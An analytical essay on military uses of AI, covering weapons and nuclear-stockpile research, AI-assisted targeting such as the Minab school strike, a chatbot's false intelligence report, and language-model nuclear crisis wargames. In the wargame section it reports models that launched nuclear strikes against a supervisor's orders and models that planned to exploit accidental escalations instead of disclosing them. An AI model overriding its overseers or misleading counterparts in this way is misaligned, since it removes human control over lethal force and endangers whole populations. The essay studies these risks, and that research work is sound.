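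Missiles are harder to make in large numbers because they need rocket motors or jet engines, and materials that can withstand extreme heat. AI may help find those materials. Generous and colleagues cite a search that predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Finding that many at the earlier rate would have taken about 160 years. But a compound predicted to be stable may be impossible to make in bulk, or useless in a missile.

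### Nuclear-stockpile science

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Its laboratories check the arsenal using simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of old tests. AI is fairly well suited to all of this work. Seven of the Genesis Mission's first 26 challenges concerned nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

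One of the seven would turn eight decades of paper notes, drawings and photographs into data that simulations can use. Another would help schedule and run experiments, because the facilities have limited capacity and, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, backlogs. Others would help trace nuclear material to its source or speed up the handover from weapon designers to factories. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that this was the next step in a long history of computing at the laboratories, and that nobody was proposing to let AI launch weapons. He also warned that many people treat AI as an oracle.

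In December 2025, NNSA said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", and listed faster nuclear weapons development among its aims (NNSA, 2025). It did not define "self-improving". It most likely meant a model that becomes more accurate as it takes in new experiments and simulations, which is far from an intelligence explosion, where AI designs its own successors. NNSA has also announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

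Without explosive tests, AI will probably be more useful for maintaining known warheads than for inventing new ones. A model trained on data from old tests can estimate how an ageing component affects a familiar design. For a radically new design, it would have to extrapolate, and nobody could fully check the result without a nuclear explosion. Under the department's July plans, weapon professionals remain responsible for the most important technical judgements.

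Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. Their main worry is that a rival using AI might find a weakness in US nuclear forces faster than the United States could modify submarines or warheads to remove it. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where large numbers of AI agents would search for such threats first. The proposal would bring more money and computing power to laboratories like their own, but they are right that AI could find weaknesses faster than hardware can be changed. The attacker would also be slowed by hardware, because it would have to build a weapon to exploit the weakness.

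Outside critics worry more about secrecy and misuse. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, argues that the laboratory needs close public scrutiny because it combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal researcher who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster science could also produce dangerous knowledge. He would spend some of the Genesis budget on countermeasures and on protecting the results from theft.

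### Biological and chemical agents

International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and the Genesis challenges in this area are defensive ones, such as detecting a biological attack early and tracing its source. Claims about offensive uses come from commentators such as Goldstein, who writes that self-improving AI could design biological and chemical weapons that no human has ever thought of. He offers no experimental evidence for this, and notes that Anthropic's report on self-improvement does not discuss it.

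Anthropic tests its models for such risks against two thresholds, one for help with known weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. This assessment, which Anthropic made of its own product, suggests that AI can already help such groups, but that the invention of new weapons that Goldstein describes remains unproven.

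The best experiment on beginners is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. So few people finished the core set that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

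The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared. The trial also provides little evidence about a military programme, which would employ trained scientists and gain most from help with problems that experts find hard. Anthropic's finding about well-resourced groups is more relevant to such a programme, though a state would still have to make, test and deliver any weapon AI helped it design.

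## Choosing targets with AI

Most weapons designed with AI are still years from service, but armed forces already use AI to choose targets for the weapons they have.

### From sensor data to a strike

Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications produce far more data than analysts can examine. Targeting begins with detection, when people or software search this data for anything of military interest, such as a truck that might carry a missile launcher. Analysts then nominate some of these objects for attack, add whatever else they know about them and rank them. During human review, other analysts check the intelligence, lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander approves or rejects it. After a strike, analysts assess the damage by comparing images from before and after, and decide whether to attack again.

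AI can help at every step. Image-recognition software can find the truck, and other programs can link it to an intercepted call, rank it as a target and suggest which aircraft could reach it. A language model can summarise the file for the commander. After the strike, software can compare the images.

The reviewer typically sees a marker on a map, an image with a box around the object, a label, a confidence score and a suggested priority. A high score means that the object closely resembles the examples used to train the software. It does not mean that an attack would be lawful, and the label may still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The reviewer also cannot see reports held in other databases. Damage assessment can repeat an error in the file. If a school is listed as a barracks and then destroyed, the assessment will count a destroyed barracks.

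Some weapons can attack without a human reviewing the target first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the same loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy drone, may need human authorisation to attack on one mission and attack on its own on another.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that an Army corps using Maven had matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The software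 has changed since then, so these figures may no longer hold. According to Vincent, use of Maven surged in 2026 after Pentagon leaders ordered its conversion into a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested Maven on a much larger scale. Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into the system, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though not necessarily the ones Maven had suggested. Many teams worked in parallel, and some had prepared targets in advance. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but Maven helped them do much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause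 the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military facility. Satellite images had shown the new walls, separate entrances and playground for years, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates.

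The original mistake was therefore human. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to attack, and Zee News reports that none of their members reviewed the school site. US doctrine includes an optional further check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

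Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so the public evidence does not establish how much the software contributed.

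### The Chinese ship

General-purpose chatbots can also influence a decision to use force, even though nobody designed them for targeting, because an analyst can ask them about intelligence as easily as about a budget. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give AI models to all three million civilian and military personnel in the department, "at all classification levels". Users of GenAI.mil entered tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

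One analyst's use of a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in the Indian Express, summarizes their account in detail.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

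Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence behind the report. They found the mistake and halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

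CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, but the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter cites the same press reports, so it does not independently confirm either one.

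If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI was as harmful as the first. People are more likely to doubt a chatbot's answer than a report in the standard format, which looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence. By the time somebody went back to that evidence and found the mistake, aircraft were already flying. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military had no common rules for checking AI output. Several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

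### Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel has used AI to propose thousands of targets in Gaza. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list its Lavender system as deployed. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The army approved its wide use after checking several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

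Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its target-generating software could produce 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. The military has disputed Abraham's account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

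If 37,000 people were on the list and 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million. A system can therefore classify nearly everyone it screens correctly and still put thousands of the wrong people on a target list.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose that a detector scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are true targets, or 1 in every 1,000. It finds 99 per cent of the true targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. It will correctly flag 99 targets, but it will also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless objects. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged objects are real, or about 9 per cent:

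$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.001\times0.99}{0.001\times0.99+0.999\times0.01}\approx 0.09$$

The result depends heavily on how common true targets are to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate.

| True targets per 1,000 objects | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged objects that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 92% |

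The same detector would thus be right far more often about the objects it flagged in a tank battle than about those it flagged in a city. Checking every flagged object again would also help. A second check that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently would keep 98 of the 99 real targets and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 91 per cent of those left would be real. But if the second check used the same image or the same outdated record, it would probably repeat the mistake. According to The Decoder, analysts looked at the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the database.

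Human review could in principle be this second check, but it takes time. One person would need 183 hours to review the 1,098 flagged objects at ten minutes each, or about six hours at 20 seconds each. A fairly careful reviewer who approved 95 per cent of the real targets and rejected 90 per cent of the false ones would still approve 100 false targets along with 94 real ones.

Reviewers are more likely to become careless with a system that is usually right than with one that raises ten false alarms for every real target, which they would learn to distrust. When the system is usually right, checking seems like a waste of time. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a computer's suggestions automation bias. Time pressure makes it worse, since approving a target takes one click, while rejecting it may require searching for contrary evidence and explaining the decision to a superior. Reviewers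 may also never learn which of their approvals were wrong. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that people overloaded with data would end up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

MINT Research also found that none of the papers it examined specified how to measure whether human control was meaningful, for instance by setting a minimum time for reviewing each target. One possible test would be to add known false targets to an exercise and count how many the reviewers approved.

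### Whether AI would make fewer mistakes than people

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which found that US forces had misidentified their targets in about half of the cases it examined. If AI became better than soldiers at recognising legitimate targets, it could prevent some such deaths.

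This is a good argument if the number of strikes stays the same, but AI may also allow more of them. Suppose a campaign without AI would kill 100 civilians, 50 of them because of misidentification. If AI halved the deaths from misidentification, 75 civilians would die. If faster targeting then led commanders to carry out a third more strikes, with the same risk in each, the total would return to 100.

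People have made mistakes like the one at Minab without AI. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told The Western Journal that US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had relied on bad map information. AI might have helped at Minab if the military had used it to look for reasons not to attack. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person check any mismatch. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that searches the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies.

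An automatic check of this kind can only use the data it can access, and commanders may treat the lack of a warning as proof that a target is safe to attack. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, and that already in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the military is adopting AI while it has fewer people who could catch its mistakes.

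### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Quantico Marine base in Virginia. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the US military's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command directs forces from all the armed services, either in one region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for one kind of task, as Cyber Command does. Two weeks later Hegseth said that each service would also set up a component command, the organisation through which it supplies forces (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

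The new command would give autonomous weapons the same status as the military's other main missions. It would not by itself give machines more freedom to choose targets, because existing Pentagon policy still requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. But neither Maven nor a chatbot is an autonomous weapon, so rules written only for autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike or the Chinese ship. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight of any system in which machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if the system only gives advice.

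### What a self-improving system would change

Testing a targeting system gives evidence about one version of it under certain conditions. Those conditions can change even if the software doesn't. An enemy may paint its trucks or put decoys beside them, and the software then performs worse than it did in the tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this decline in performance after deployment "drift", and warn that operators may be unable to detect it.

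If the system were self-improving, the software would change as well. Testers might approve a version with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and its successor might find just as many real targets but have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In the example above, the share of flagged objects that were real targets would fall from half to 9 per cent. Commanders who judged the system by how many real targets it found would see no difference. The list of flagged objects would be more than five times as long, which should alert them, but they might miss this too if their screens showed only a fixed number of candidates.

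Recursive self-improvement would normally take place in a developer's data centre, so the armed forces could keep using the old version until testers had approved the new one. But if testing took three months and a new version arrived every month, three newer versions would exist by the time the first was approved. A military that insisted on testing would lose some of the speed it wanted from the system, and it might fear that its rivals were not waiting.

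This option would disappear if the system kept changing itself in the field. Thomas Hellström argued in a 2012 paper that when a weapon adapts during use in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen, neither its designer nor its operator can be fully responsible for what it does.

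## AI advice in war planning and nuclear crises

Targeting systems help commanders decide what to attack. AI could also influence governments' decisions about whether to fight, how far to escalate and when to settle.

### Advice and delegated authority

AI can draft war plans, for example by listing five ways to break a blockade and the ships each would need. It can also play the enemy in a wargame, advise a leader during a crisis, or search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict.

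Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, distinguish AI that advises people from AI with the authority to act. They think AI is more likely to be used for advice, and that this is safer because a person can reject the advice. But automation bias could still leave AI making the decision in practice. In 2026, a false report from an AI used only for advice nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

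### The first crisis simulations

No government is known to have relied on AI in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use games to study what might happen if one did. Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments on language models. Eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The games started with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers wrote in the prompts that the actions would have real-world consequences.

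All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably. The simulated countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. They also report that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the original design to more realistic conflicts and to questions of legal risk.

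### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the simulation gave each one a number, and the side that chose the higher number gained territory. A large enough lead in territory won the game outright. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 per cent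 chance of accidentally escalating further than the model had chosen. The opponent saw the result but wasn't told it was an accident.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its level of escalation after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of nuclear use in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. But the deadline games also had different and often more frightening scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenarios.

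### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Press accounts of the study reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The paper does say that 95 per cent of games (20 out of 21) "saw tactical nuclear use (450+)". Tactical nuclear weapons are intended for military targets in or near the fighting. Option 450 is the lowest-numbered option that involves firing one, but some of the options above it are only threats.

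| Number | Option | Nuclear weapon used? |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | No |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Yes |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | Yes |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Yes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | No |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | No |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Yes |

If Payne counted every game that reached 450 or higher, his figure for nuclear use would include any game in which one side threatened to destroy cities but neither side fired a nuclear weapon. He notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games and neither side fired a nuclear weapon later, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

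Deliberate use may have been even rarer, because the counts include accidents. The paper lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, but both cases were accidents that followed a less extreme choice. In the only other case of all-out war, Gemini chose it deliberately. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, a much weaker claim that is easy to confuse with the first.

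The press figure is therefore roughly right for limited nuclear use in the games, but it is not the rate of all-out nuclear war.

### Prompts, scoring and stakes

Payne's rules and scenarios probably encouraged escalation. The side that made the more extreme move gained territory, and all-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect, which may help explain why no model made a concession. But the rules don't fully explain the models' behavior. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

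*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a different design, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. Half of the 151 scenarios were about escalation, and in these the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap in results.

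Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

$$1-0.98^{31}\approx 0.47$$

Even a tiny rate per decision would thus lead to nuclear use in almost half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that fights back, none of which a single question can reproduce.

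Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to justify.

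Critics of wargaming often say that players are reckless because games have no real victims. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suspected that players need to feel the weight of a decision. The critics' objection is weaker for AI than for people, because a language model has no life to lose in a game or a real crisis, whereas a general who is bold in a game may be terrified when the crisis is real.

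### Comparison with human players

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether AI is more dangerous than a human adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares the two in a wargame between the United States and China. The models agreed with human experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or just asked for a decision.

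*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with teams of US students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both the students and the models took more severe actions as the simulations went on, but the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. This is a reason not to judge an AI adviser by how moderate it sounds.

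A second team of students might also have disagreed with the first, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the models were wrong. Jensen and colleagues' finding that the answers were inconsistent is more useful to a defence ministry, because inconsistency is a defect whatever the right answer is. If the same briefing can produce either a nuclear threat or a conventional response by chance, a leader should not rely on a single answer.

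### Flash war

Two sides might escalate a crisis without either wanting to, if their systems reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Suppose two navies' drones patrol the same waters, and each side's software responds to any hostile act with a slightly stronger one. At one second per response, ten responses would take ten seconds. Having a person review each one for ten minutes would stretch that to an hour and 40 minutes, giving the two governments time to talk.

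The name comes from stock-market flash crashes. Within about half an hour on 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that an automated program had sold a very large number of futures contracts in an already volatile market, and that other programs had then rapidly traded them back and forth. Prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

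A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash, because nobody can pause the fighting for both sides or cancel a strike. It would also be harder to start, because nuclear weapons still need human orders, whereas trading programs have the authority to trade. Military forces also take time to move. Ships need days to reach a new position, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or between drones and air defences that already fire automatically. It could still become nuclear if leaders had to respond quickly to its results. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make this more likely, because automated warfare leaves less time to decide.

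Accidents would add to the danger. At least one accidental escalation occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games. The models could have told their opponents that a move was unintended, but some instead planned to exploit the impression it had made.

### The dead hand and human control

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, so developers have no example of a real one to train or test an AI system on.

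The Soviet Union nevertheless automated part of its nuclear command. Its Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, leaders could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not build it.

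Rendall and colleagues see the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The precedent is only partial, because officers still had to act. The system may even have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire before incoming missiles landed.

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

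These pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they allow AI in the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and control to a wider network in which AI helps sort and analyse incoming information. A software error could lead a president to launch nuclear weapons even if the president keeps sole authority over them.

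Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A state with a small arsenal and few secure bunkers may fear that an enemy could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, killing the leaders would not prevent it. The fear that AI could disarm a nuclear power would strengthen this motive for automation, whether or not AI could really do so. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

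North Korea has had a law with a similar purpose since 2022. If an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". It doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike. Giving officers the authority in advance would serve the same purpose without AI, but a dictator who fears a coup may trust software more than his generals. If software controlled the launch, a false alarm could start a nuclear war because nobody would be in a position to doubt the alarm, as Petrov did.

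### Whether AI could help prevent a war

AI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues, who worry mainly about an AI race, accept that advanced AI might be less affected by the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misjudge their rivals. It could also help monitor arms control agreements.

The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* helps to show why better judgement would matter. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A thinks it would win a war with probability $p_A$, while B puts A's chance at $p_B$. War would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will accept any share of at least $p_A - c_A$, and B will give up at most $p_B + c_B$, so a deal is possible only if

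$$p_A - p_B \le c_A + c_B$$

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of its value by going to war. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent and B puts A's chance at 40 per cent, A wants at least 0.6 of the territory and B will give up at most 0.5, so they cannot agree. If better analysis moved these estimates to 60 and 45 per cent, A would accept 0.5 and B would give up as much as 0.55, so they could settle without a war.

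Rival states might still disagree about who would win a war even if both used AI to estimate the outcome. Each would probably use its own system and its own secret data, and each would still have reasons to bluff. AI could even widen the disagreement, because a rival's AI is much harder to assess than its missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might therefore enter a war expecting to win.

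Payne's games give some evidence on how well models judge an opponent. Claude's predictions were close to the other side's actual move 66 per cent of the time, and Gemini's 51 per cent. But Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue to hold back in the turn when GPT-5.2's attack escalated to all-out nuclear war. Predictions based on a rival's past behaviour are least reliable when the rival is about to change course, which is when leaders most need them.

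People can sometimes do better than AI systems because they understand the pressures on the other side. In earlier work cited by Rendall and colleagues, Payne argued that an AI system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A less risky use of AI in a crisis would be to look for innocent explanations of an alarming report. A wrong suggestion would usually waste some of analysts' time, whereas a false warning could lead a government to attack.

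## Whether the first state to superintelligence could defeat a nuclear rival

Bad AI advice can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, but both sides still enter the crisis able to retaliate. The race argument depends on one side losing that ability.

### What a decisive advantage would require

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what would have to be true for the first state with superintelligence to gain a "decisive military advantage", close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. They oppose a race but accept its premises for the sake of argument.

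One of Katzke and Futerman's conditions is that superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If weapons improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. They would also see the danger coming and could interfere. The leap therefore has to be too big for anyone to match before the leader can use it. Their other condition is that superintelligence must undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

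The first state to reach superintelligence could still be unable to defeat a nuclear rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the owner's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power grid and other infrastructure might give its owner subnuclear dominance, but the victim could still fire its nuclear missiles.

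James Fearon explains why this difference matters in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail. Even a state with unbeatable drones and an economy multiplied by AI could not safely march on the capital of a rival that could still destroy some of its cities. It might well win smaller contests over territory that mattered less to the rival.

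### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A disarming strike has to destroy every weapon that could reach the attacker's cities. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are harder to find than silos because they move. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and pinpoint mobile launchers.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last Columbia-class submarine had gone on its first deployment, the science would be fifty years ahead of what its designers might have expected at the end of its service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, and a century of research might still not produce a reliable way to find submarines.

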